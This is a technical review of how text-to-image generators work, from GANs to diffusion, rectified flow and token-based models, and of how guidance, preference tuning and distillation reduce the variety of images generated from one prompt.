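In *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019), Mao, Lee and colleagues measured how much the noise contributed to variety in *StackGAN++*, the successor to StackGAN. They averaged LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's features, over pairs of bird images made from the same sentence. The average was 0.362 with conditioning augmentation active and 0.156 when they fixed the sampled caption so that only the noise varied. They argued that generators tend to ignore the noise because the caption contains more numbers and has more structure.

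Their remedy rewards the generator directly for responding to noise. It takes two noise inputs with the same caption $c$ and raises the ratio

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ms}} = \frac{d_I\big(G(c, z_1),\, G(c, z_2)\big)}{d_z(z_1, z_2)},$$

where $d_I$ and $d_z$ add up the absolute differences between the two images and between the two noise inputs. A generator that ignores the noise scores 0. Of all these training methods, this is the only one whose formula compares two images from the same caption.

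| *StackGAN++* on birds | LPIPS (higher = more varied) | FID (lower = better) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the noise varies | 0.156 | 27.12 |
| Same, with the new term | 0.207 | 27.94 |
| Noise and sampled caption vary | 0.362 | 25.99 |
| Same, with the new term | 0.373 | 25.53 |

The term increased the variety due to noise by about a third, and the changes in FID were smaller than the variation between repeated trials. When the sampled caption also varied, the gain was only 3%. The term has no upper limit, so its weight matters. In a separate task, drawing building façades from layouts, tripling the weight made training unstable. FID rose from 92 to 338, and variety fell.

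### What replaced these methods

Researchers seem to have dropped GAN-INT when they moved to diffusion models. Systems that train on hundreds of millions of captions have fewer gaps between captions to fill, and they can handle blends without special training. In *One-Way Ticket* (2025), a fast model derived from a diffusion model produces smoothly changing images from blended prompts it wasn't trained on. Researchers now mostly blend embeddings in models that are already trained. *Which Way from B to A* (2025) does this to study how Stable Diffusion arranges its prompts, while noting evidence that blending the prompts alone gives sub-par transitions. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) uses a method related to mixup, combining the embeddings of two photographs to generate more varied pictures for training other networks.

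Conditioning augmentation has a close descendant that works without retraining. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, add random numbers $n$ to the prompt's embedding $y$ while a diffusion model is making an image:

$$\hat{y} = \sqrt{\gamma}\,y + s\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,n.$$

$s$ sets the strength, and $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1 as the image forms. At first the model receives only random numbers in place of the prompt, so different runs can produce different compositions. By the end it receives the exact prompt. In Stable Diffusion, at a setting that normally makes images more alike, this method raised the Vendi score, the effective number of different images, from 4.80 to 6.41. FID improved from 49.48 to 44.16, but precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, fell from 0.67 to 0.63. *TPSO* (2025) also varies the prompt's embedding in a trained model, but optimises the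 changes instead of drawing them at random.

The problem that Mao's group worked on has returned in recent systems. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little variation when they repeatedly sampled two fast models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, with the same prompt. Their method leaves the model unchanged and optimises the starting noise until the images differ.

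Distillation, which developers often use to make image generation faster, is part of the cause of lost variety. It trains a "student" model to do in a few steps what a "teacher" does in dozens. A common form penalises the student for images that the teacher would rarely make, but not for leaving out kinds of image that the teacher does make. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, traced most of the loss to the student's first step. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they measured variety as one minus the average similarity between images of the same prompt. The four-step student scored 0.214 and its 28-step teacher 0.269. Replacing only the student's first step with the teacher's raised the score to 0.312, so the later steps could still produce varied images.

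Running the teacher is slow, so the team added 72,192 trainable numbers to the two-billion-parameter student, active only in the first step. Training adjusts them until the student's first step ends close to where the teacher would be, given the same prompt and noise. This also teaches the student how far apart two different noise inputs should lead. If $e$ and $e'$ are the student's errors for two independent noise inputs, then

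$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e - e' \rVert^2 \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2,$$

so reducing the individual errors limits the error in the difference. Mao's ratio pushes images apart without limit, whereas here the teacher provides a target for the difference. Variety rose to 0.294 and FID improved from 37.38 to 33.48, while two scores that predict human preference fell by 0.7% and 1.5%.

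## How do today's generators turn a prompt into an image?

Most current generators either remove noise from an image step by step or predict the image as a sequence of tokens, and some probably do both. Both kinds usually work with images compressed by another network, so that there is less to generate, and they increasingly use a language model to process the prompt.

### Removing noise

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the training method that made diffusion competitive with GANs. Its model took no prompt and learned to produce images like those in one collection, such as photographs of churches.

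Training begins by damaging real images. Take an image $x_0$, with each colour value scaled to between −1 and 1, and mix it with noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 along the way. At step 1,000 the weight on the image is only about 0.006, so practically nothing but noise is left. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate,

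$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2.$$

Knowing the noise is as good as knowing the image. Suppose one colour value is $x_0 = 1$, the noise for it is −0.5, and $t$ is a step with a weight of 0.8 on the image and 0.6 on the noise. The noisy value is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = 0.5.$$

If the network correctly estimates the noise as −0.5, rearranging the formula recovers the original:

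$$\frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times (-0.5)}{0.8} = 1.$$

An estimate of 0 would give 0.625. A value of 0.5 could come from many combinations of image and noise, so the network has to use the surrounding pixels. If they look like part of a cardinal's wing, for example, a strong red is more likely than a weak one.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards. Each step computes

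$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a number slightly below 1 and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. The bracket removes a little of the estimated noise. The last term adds some fresh noise $z$, except at the final step.

A squared error produced blurry averages in the earliest generators, but it works here because the program moves in small steps. At the start, when the image is almost all noise, the best estimate of the noise points towards the average of all the images the model might produce. The program moves only slightly in that direction. The result rules out some of the possible images, so the next estimate points towards the average of a smaller set. By the last steps only one possible image is left, so the average is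 sharp.

Ho and colleagues also found that the plain squared error above worked best. On CIFAR-10, it gave an FID of 3.17, against 13.51 for the weighted version that their theory prescribed. The plain version puts less weight on images that are already nearly clean, so training focuses more on the harder cases.

The loss also encourages variety because it covers every training image. A network that had never learned blue birds would make large errors whenever one came up. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) lists freedom from mode collapse among the advantages of diffusion over GANs. However, guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect during sampling, removes some of that variety.

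### Working on a compressed image

Rombach and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computation that diffusion models require. By their estimate, training the most powerful models took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Producing 50,000 images took about five days on a newer A100. Much of this computation went into fine details that people can't perceive.

They therefore split the job in two. First they trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The set of possible grids is called the latent space. Then they trained a diffusion model to add and remove noise in this space, with the same loss as before. The decoder runs only once, after the last denoising step.

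Early versions of Stable Diffusion, which use this design, shrink each side of the image eightfold and keep four numbers per position. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the saving is

$$\frac{512 \times 512 \times 3}{64 \times 64 \times 4} = \frac{786{,}432}{16{,}384} = 48.$$

This design still uses a technique from GANs. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly against a discriminator that evaluates patches of the reconstructed image, which keeps the decoder's output from being blurry. One version also adds a slight KL penalty, like the one in StackGAN, to keep the latent values from spreading too widely.

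The decoder can't restore what the encoder has discarded, and small lettering degrades first. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an autoencoder that compresses images sixteenfold on each side but stores 64 numbers per position. A 2,048 by 2,048 pixel image then has 16,384 latent positions, where eightfold compression would leave 65,536. The team measured reconstruction by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score on which higher is better. On ordinary photographs, the new autoencoder scored 33.42, the same as its eightfold predecessor. On images full of text, it scored 32.81 to the predecessor's 36.63, despite extra training on documents, slides and posters. That gap corresponds to about 2.4 times the squared error.

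A latent space that reconstructs images well can still be hard for a diffusion model to learn. The Qwen team dealt with this by pushing the latent numbers to reflect what an image depicts, strongly at first and less as training went on. The team also dropped the discriminator, which it found largely redundant at this scale.

### Connecting words to places in the image

A diffusion model also needs to know what to draw. Rombach and colleagues supplied the prompt to the denoising network through cross-attention, a more general form of the word weighting in AttnGAN:

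$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each position in the latent image contributes a row to $Q$ (the queries), and each word of the prompt contributes a row to both $K$ (the keys) and $V$ (the values). A position's score for a word is the inner product of its query and the word's key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function, the same exponential formula that AttnGAN used, turns the scores into weights for mixing the words' values. Training adjusts the layers that produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$.

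Suppose the prompt is "red bird blue branch". At a position where the branch is forming, "blue" and "branch" each score 2, while "red" and "bird" each score 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are about 0.44 each for "blue" and "branch" and 0.06 each for "red" and "bird". A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so a little of "red" still reaches the branch. If the scores were closer together, the colours could easily end up on the wrong objects.

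The network does this in several layers and again at every denoising step, so the weights can change as shapes emerge from the noise.

### Straight paths and transformers

Newer diffusion models mostly replace the noising formula with a simpler one. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) applied this method, rectified flow, to large text-to-image models. It joins image and noise by a straight line,

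$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

with $t$ now running from 0 (the image) to 1 (the noise). Along this line the value changes at a constant rate, $\epsilon - x_0$, which is called the velocity. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert (\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t,t) \rVert^2.$$

With the same image value of 1 and noise of −0.5 as before, the velocity is −1.5. Halfway along the line, the value is 0.25. Following the velocity backwards from there for half a unit of time gives $0.25 - 0.5 \times (-1.5) = 1$, the original value.

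To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, takes a small step back along it, and repeats. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but the learned paths bend because training pairs images with noise at random. The lines joining each image to its noise cross, and at a crossing the network can only learn an average direction. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes straightening the paths by generating images with the trained model, pairing each with the noise it came from, and training again on those pairs. Even without this, a few dozen steps are usually enough. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40, and the Qwen team distilled it into a version that takes four.

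The denoising network has also changed. Ho's and Rombach's groups both used a U-Net, which shrinks its input through convolutional layers and then enlarges it again. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The older cross-attention passes information only from the words to the image, but this transformer passes it both ways, so the numbers for "branch" can also change as the picture forms. Words and image positions have separate sets of weights but take part in the same attention step. The paper found that the models improved predictably with size, and that lower validation loss went with better images, as judged by both automatic scores and people. These results gave developers a reason to build larger models.

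Some newer models drop the separate weights. According to i-SCOOP, Ideogram 4 joins the words and the image positions into one sequence and sends it through a single 34-layer transformer. Ideogram (2026) released the weights in June 2026 and lists the model at 9.3 billion parameters. FLUX.2, from the original creators of Stable Diffusion, also combines a transformer with straight-path training. Its largest open-weight version has 32 billion parameters according to a University of Virginia course guide, compared with about 860 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

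### Predicting an image piece by piece

Another network has to turn images into tokens before a model can learn to predict them. OpenAI's first DALL·E, from 2021, reduced a 256 by 256 pixel image to a 32 by 32 grid and gave each cell one of 8,192 possible tokens. The caption and the 1,024 image tokens formed a single sequence, and the model learned to predict each token from everything before it.

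NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image, released in November 2026, works in much the same way but has far better components. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an encoder that divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into 24 numbers. The encoder then replaces those numbers with the closest match in a fixed codebook of 196,560 entries, and the token is that entry's position in the codebook. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes 4,096 tokens. Each patch holds 768 colour values, but its token holds less than 18 bits, so it can record only roughly what the patch looks like. A decoder reconstructs the pixels from the whole grid of tokens. NVIDIA trained the decoder partly against a discriminator, which the Qwen team had found unnecessary for its own autoencoder.

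With $x$ for the prompt and $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for the image tokens, the model assigns a whole image the probability

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}).$$

Generators that build an image token by token produce varied results because they draw each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, not because they start from random noise. Each draw affects later ones. A patch of snow in the top corner makes snow more likely in the patches that follow, and a single early choice may determine the whole background.

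NVIDIA made this model by further training a language model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on about 374 million captioned images, 48 million of which were synthetic pictures from a diffusion model called Z-Image. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. It needs no separate text encoder because the language model it was built from already processes text.

A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards good pictures directly. In each of 200 rounds, the model drew 32 candidates for each of 48 prompts, about 307,000 images in all. A vision-language model scored each one, with 70% of the score for agreement with the prompt and 30% for image quality. If a candidate scored $R_i$, and the group of 32 had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage was roughly

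$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training made the tokens of candidates that scored above their group's average more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. The model learned little from groups whose scores hardly differed, so NVIDIA discarded them and later introduced harder prompts. The Qwen team adapted this method to its diffusion model.

Predicting tokens in order is slow, and the model normally can't go back and change one. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image*, another NVIDIA project from 2026, starts with every token hidden and fills in many at once over several rounds. Earlier models of this type couldn't revise a token after revealing it either, so NVIDIA added a way to edit tokens during generation. On the project's demonstration page, NVIDIA says the model is 42.4 times as fast as Emu3.5, an earlier token-based model.

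Token prediction reached a mass audience in March 2025, when OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", meaning that it predicts each piece from the pieces before it. The addendum contrasts this with DALL·E, "which operates as a diffusion model", but that is true only of DALL·E 2 and 3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the company trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so it could learn how images relate to one another as well as to words.

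The Verge reported that GPT-4o generates images from left to right and top to bottom. OpenAI's Gabriel Goh speculated that this might be why the model was better at rendering text and giving each object its own attributes. That is plausible, but Qwen-Image-2.0 and FLUX.2 also render legible text without generating images in this order. Better training captions and a stronger model for interpreting prompts may matter more.

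### Where the understanding of language comes from

Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP. CLIP's training compared every image in a batch of 32,768 with every caption in it. If $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $c_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, the loss for the images is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau)},$$

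where $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches. A second term does the same from captions to images.

CLIP can usually match an image to its caption within a batch without using grammar. A photograph of a red bird on a blue branch rarely shares a batch with one of a blue bird on a red branch, so knowing which words appear is nearly always enough to find the right caption. This helps explain why CLIPScore has trouble with swapped colours. CLIP's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, so longer prompts are cut off.

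Developers first added encoders trained only on text. The University of Virginia guide lists two CLIP encoders for Stable Diffusion 3 alongside T5, a Google language model that handles long and detailed prompts much better than CLIP. Developers then adopted full language models. FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small. Ideogram 4 uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and takes internal numbers from 13 of its layers. Qwen-Image-2.0 also uses Qwen3-VL, which stays unchanged during training, and accepts prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

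A good reader is of little use if the training captions are bad. A web photograph of a cardinal on a snowy branch may have the caption "Our garden last winter", from which a generator can learn nothing about cardinals. So developers now have vision-language models write new captions, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3 in 2023. The Qwen team uses four kinds:

- General captions describe the objects, the setting and where things are, in several languages and at different lengths.
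- Text captions copy out the writing on slides, posters and comics and describe the layout.
- Knowledge captions add background information that the picture alone doesn't show.
- Structured captions list the parts of a diagram and how they connect.

NVIDIA likewise had Qwen models annotate its training images, and used the largest of them to remove captions that didn't match.

A model trained on long, careful captions may do poorly when a user types a short prompt like "bird in snow", so many systems rewrite the prompt first. DALL·E 3 used ChatGPT to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions. The Qwen-Image-2.0 team built a dedicated rewriter with nine billion parameters. To create training examples, they had a language model take detailed image descriptions and make them more colloquial or leave out the lighting, layout or background. The rewriter learned to reverse these changes.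 The team then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using other models to score the images generated from its rewrites.

The rewriter can also add information that the prompt lacks. One of the team's example prompts asks for an ink painting with the complete text of "Yellow Crane Tower", a classical Chinese poem, but doesn't quote the poem. The system has to supply the words, and a language model is more likely than an image model to have learned them. The rewriter also fills in details that the user left open. If it turns every "bird in snow" into a cardinal at dawn, new noise will produce different images, but they will all show a cardinal at dawn.

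### What developers have disclosed

The designs of open-weight models are fairly well known because anyone can inspect the files. Companies that sell access to closed models publish much less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes features and safety tests but not how the model makes an image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, names two new models but describes the sources of their training data only broadly, as the public internet, partner companies, and users and trainers. Google has said that Nano Banana 2 builds on its language model Gemini 3 Flash, but *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists the rendering model, parameter count and training methods as undisclosed.

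| System | How it makes the image | What reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Rectified flow with a transformer | Mistral Small |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Diffusion with a transformer | A rewriter, then Qwen3-VL |
| Ideogram 4 | Rectified flow with a transformer | Qwen3-VL |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Image tokens, one at a time | The same network |
| GPT-4o | Autoregressive, details undisclosed | The same network |
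| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nano Banana 2 | Final rendering undisclosed | Gemini 3 Flash |

According to the "best guesses" in the newsletter Interconnects, GPT-4o first generates a rough image piece by piece and then passes it to a diffusion model. The diffusion model would start from this draft instead of random noise. OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to check this, and later OpenAI models may work differently.

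The guess is technically reasonable, since researchers have published hybrids of this kind. In principle, the language model can set the layout and the diffusion model can add the fine detail that tokens lose. *Fast-ARDiff* (2025) reports that these hybrids produce good structure and high fidelity but are too slow for real-time use, because they run two step-by-step processes one after the other.

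### Planning before drawing

Several 2026 systems process a prompt extensively before generating an image. OpenAI's thinking mode, introduced with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, can reason about a prompt, search the web for current information and produce several images from one request. Google's Nano Banana 2 can search for both text and images, and offers minimal and high levels of reasoning. Neither company has explained how the resulting plan is passed to the component that generates the image.

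NVIDIA has explained this for the system around Nemotron-Labs-Image, in which ordinary language models do the planning. If a user asks for a photograph, the process is as follows:

1. A vision-language model decides what kind of output the request needs. The system searches the web or fetches reference pictures only if outside facts or a particular appearance matter.
2. A large language model writes a plan for the image.
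3. The image generator draws up to four candidates from the plan.
4. The vision-language model compares the candidates with the original request and keeps the best one.

For charts, slides and web pages, the system writes code instead, because code is easy to correct. For web pages, it then renders the result and looks for faults such as overlapping text or missing parts. It traces each fault to the plan, a picture or the code, and repairs only that part. It accepts up to three repairs in at most eight attempts. A repaired version replaces the earlier one only if the vision-language model rates it as better with a confidence of at least 0.75. In one example, a chart of city populations was missing bars, and the repair restored all 20 along with their labels.

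With the same image generator, the full system raised the score on GenEval2, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, from 31.71 to 52.56. On WISE Verified, whose prompts require knowledge of the world, the score rose from 46.30 to 88.60. The larger gain on WISE is consistent with the planner supplying facts that the generator lacks. For example, a language model can change "the national bird of the United States" to "a bald eagle", which is a much easier prompt for the generator.

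Generating several candidates also helps. If each has an independent 50% chance of being right, at least one of four will be right about 94% of the time, though the judge still has to pick it. The system repairs web pages but not photographs, so if all four candidates show an eagle with three legs, it can only choose the best of them.

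## Why does closer obedience to the prompt make images more alike?

Most diffusion models follow a prompt closely because the sampling program exaggerates the prompt's effect, a method called guidance. Guidance shifts the output towards the images that fit the prompt best, so stronger guidance produces fewer kinds of image. Tuning a model on human preferences or distilling it to work in a few steps can narrow the range further. Researchers can recover some of the lost variety, but the images then usually match the prompt less closely, look worse or take longer to compute.

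### Exaggerating the prompt's effect

Without guidance, even large text-to-image models tend to produce incoherent images that don't match the prompt. The reasons for this are unclear, according to *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024).

The first form of guidance steered the diffusion model with a separate classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) removed the classifier. They trained a model to generate images from category labels, replacing the label with a blank for a random share of the images. Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and blanking 50% worked worse. Text-to-image developers do the same with captions, so one network learns to predict the noise both with and without a prompt.

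At each sampling step, the program computes both predictions and multiplies the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

The guidance strength $g$ is a number that the user or developer chooses. At $g = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Suppose that for one value in the image, the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a strength of 7.5, the program uses

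$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 2.45,$$

which is far beyond either prediction. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with $w = g - 1$, so this would be $w = 6.5$ in their paper.) The network has to run twice at every step, which roughly doubles the work.

To see why variety falls, it helps to know that a noise prediction is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of the noisy image, with the sign reversed. Removing the predicted noise moves the image towards more probable ones. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$, Bayes' rule gives

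$$\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image. The difference between the two predictions therefore reflects only $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that an image like this one would have this caption. Multiplying the difference by $g$ amounts to raising that probability to the power $g$, which suggests that guidance samples from

$$p_g(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^g.$$

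Two equally common kinds of image might match the prompt "a small red bird". One shows the bird on a bare branch and fits the caption with probability 0.9. The other shows it half hidden by leaves and fits with probability 0.6. At strength 1, they appear in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, or 60% and 40% of the time. At strength 5, the ratio is $0.9^5$ to $0.6^5$, or about 88% to 12%. At 7.5, it is about 95% to 5%. The second kind becomes rare, even though it also matches the prompt, because it is a less obvious example of the caption.

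### What guidance really samples

This sharpened distribution is an idealisation, because the program applies the rule to noisy images at every step, and sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from sharpening the clean one and then adding noise. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that the difference can be large, using a case in which each "image" is a single number. The numbers have a variance of 2 without a prompt and 1 with one. At guidance strength 5, the idealised formula gives a variance of 0.33. The original diffusion sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, gives 0.22, and a common sampler that adds none gives 0.06. The two samplers agree when there is no guidance.

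Guidance can also remove whole kinds of image. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested guidance on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks, using perfect noise predictions. At guidance strength 6, the sampler produced almost no samples from one peak. Turning guidance off during the early, noisy steps restored that peak. In real models, they found that early guidance pushed the images for a prompt towards a handful of "template images".

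In November 2026, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact formula for a more realistic case. They assume that the model with a prompt has learned several distinct clusters of images, while the model without one has learned only a single broad blur. The guided distribution is then

$$p_g(x \mid c) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{g-1}{2g}\,\lVert z(x) \rVert^2\right)\hat{p}_g(x \mid c),$$

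where $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to image $x$, with its size measured relative to the spread of the noise. In $\hat{p}_g$, each cluster lies $g$ times as far from the average image as it did before. That exaggerates whatever distinguishes the cluster, and may help explain the oversaturated colours that *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) lists among the effects of guidance. The exponential factor favours images whose starting noise was close to zero, so the results crowd around the one image that zero noise would produce. But the fraction in the exponent is 0.4 at strength 5 and never reaches 0.5. The team also proved a limit on the crowding that holds at any strength.

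They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds at guidance strength 1, such as a subject facing left or right. If both kinds are equally common and fit the caption equally well, the idealised formula predicts an even split at every strength. Instead, in 512 images per setting, the kind that matched the near-zero-noise image made up a growing share as strength increased, although the other never disappeared. So guidance can make most subjects face left even when the prompt gives no reason to prefer that direction.

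### The price of guidance

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet by generating 50,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels at each guidance strength. Unlike FID, the Inception score doesn't account for variety within a category.

| Strength $g$ | FID (lower = better) | Inception score (higher = better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

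A little guidance improved both scores. With more, individual images kept getting clearer, but the collection moved away from the real photographs. Text-to-image models normally use guidance strengths well above the one that gives the best FID in this table. Tang and colleagues, for example, used a strength of 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 4.5 for its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The best strength for labels may not be the best for captions, since captions specify much more.

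*T-DIG* (2026) reports that, with four images per caption, lowering the guidance on Qwen-Image reduced VQAScore, a measure of how well images match the text, by about 0.019 for every 0.1 gained on a Vendi-based variety score. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Across the models with adjustable guidance, the loss ranged from 0.019 to 0.038. But lowering guidance on Qwen-Image raised variety by at most 0.13, while other methods raised it by up to three times as much. Strong guidance at sampling time is therefore only part of the reason that Qwen-Image's images look alike.

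### How alike images from one prompt are

The same project collected 405 requests from 58 people, who saw four images for a prompt of their own and then named something they wanted to vary, such as the camera angle or the breed of a dog. Four open-weight models showed little variation in these aspects by default.

| Model | Variety in the requested aspect | Text agreement (VQAScore) |
|---|---|---|
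| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 0.889 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.143 | 0.912 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 0.831 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | 0.801 |

For a set of four images, a score of 0.124 corresponds to a Vendi score of about 1.4, meaning the set is about as varied as 1.4 completely different images. This probably overstates how alike the images are. People chose the aspect after seeing the images, so they may have asked for whatever was missing, and even the most varied sets in the study scored only about 0.4. Still, the two models that followed prompts best also produced the least varied images. This is suggestive at most, because there were only four models and they differ in many other ways.

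Newer generators are not always less varied than older ones. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, a Google DeepMind team had people compare sets of eight images from five models, on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, two of the newer models, did at least as well as every other model, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not beat any. All five models predate the ones in *T-DIG*.

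The DeepMind study also shows how hard variety is to judge. On sets of eight images with known answers, experts chose correctly 27% of the time when they weren't told which attribute to consider, and 78% of the time when they knew the attribute and first counted its different values. With the best choice of image features, the Vendi score matched the human verdict about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the two models being compared were further apart. A small difference in automatic scores is therefore weak evidence that one model's images are more varied than another's.

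### Preference tuning, distillation and rewriting

Developers often tune a generator with reinforcement learning so that its images score higher on a model of human preferences. This model scores each image separately. If a left-facing cardinal scores 0.81 and a right-facing one 0.80, the generator maximises its average score by drawing the left-facing one every time.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety FLUX.1-dev lost after tuning with a method called Flow-GRPO. They wrote 3,200 prompts that call for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. Tuning raised the predicted preference score from 0.310 to 0.367, but the score for coverage of art styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044 and the score for variation in tone fell from 0.408 to 0.168. The tuned model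 drew almost the same face for prompts that asked for different people. Its images became more alike even though it also got worse at including the objects and attributes in a prompt.

Every prompt was different, so this test measures variety across prompts rather than among images from one prompt. A model that draws the same face for many descriptions probably also produces similar images from a single description, but Chen's team didn't test that. Their remedy corrects the preference model's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. They first learn an adjustment to that model's text embedding while the generator stays fixed, then tune the generator on the adjusted score. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above that of the untuned model, and predicted preference still improved to 0.343.

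Distillation has a similar effect. Tang and colleagues report that FLUX.1-dev scored 0.242 for variety over 28 steps, while a four-step student distilled from it scored 0.158. The student still scored slightly higher than its teacher on two measures of predicted preference and one of aesthetics, so a developer who checked only those measures would have seen an improvement. The team's correction to the first step raised the variety score to 0.234.

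The first step matters because, as *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) found, distilled models fix most of an image's structure in that step, while their teachers take about 30% of the sampling process to do so. The teacher's guidance also carries over to the distilled model. *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation* (2025) reports that lower guidance during distillation improves variety. When Tang's team raised the teacher's guidance strength from 1 to 10 while training their correction, variety fell from 0.313 to 0.287. Users often can't undo this, because models like FLUX.2 [klein] have the guidance built in and no setting to lower it.

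The evidence on automatic prompt rewriting is less direct. Reusing one rewritten prompt gives every image the same added details, but it is unclear how much variety commercial systems lose this way. Rewriting the prompt separately for each image increases variety. In *T-DIG*, a language model was given an aspect to vary and wrote four versions of each prompt, and Qwen-Image generated all four images from the same starting noise. The text alone raised variety in that aspect from 0.124 to 0.268.

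### Weakening the prompt early, or guiding with a weaker model

The simplest remedy is to use guidance for only part of the process. Early steps set the composition, and guidance reduces variety most there, while in late steps it is largely unnecessary. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied it only in the middle, at 6 of 32 steps in their best run on ImageNet. This improved the FID of a large model from 1.81 to 1.40. Most of the gain came from recall, the share of the variety in real images that the generator covers, while the realism of individual images changed little. The method also allowed a higher guidance strength, 2.0 instead of 1.2, and saved some computation. Judging by eye, the team found that in Stable Diffusion XL the method kept images crisp while making compositions more varied and colours less saturated.

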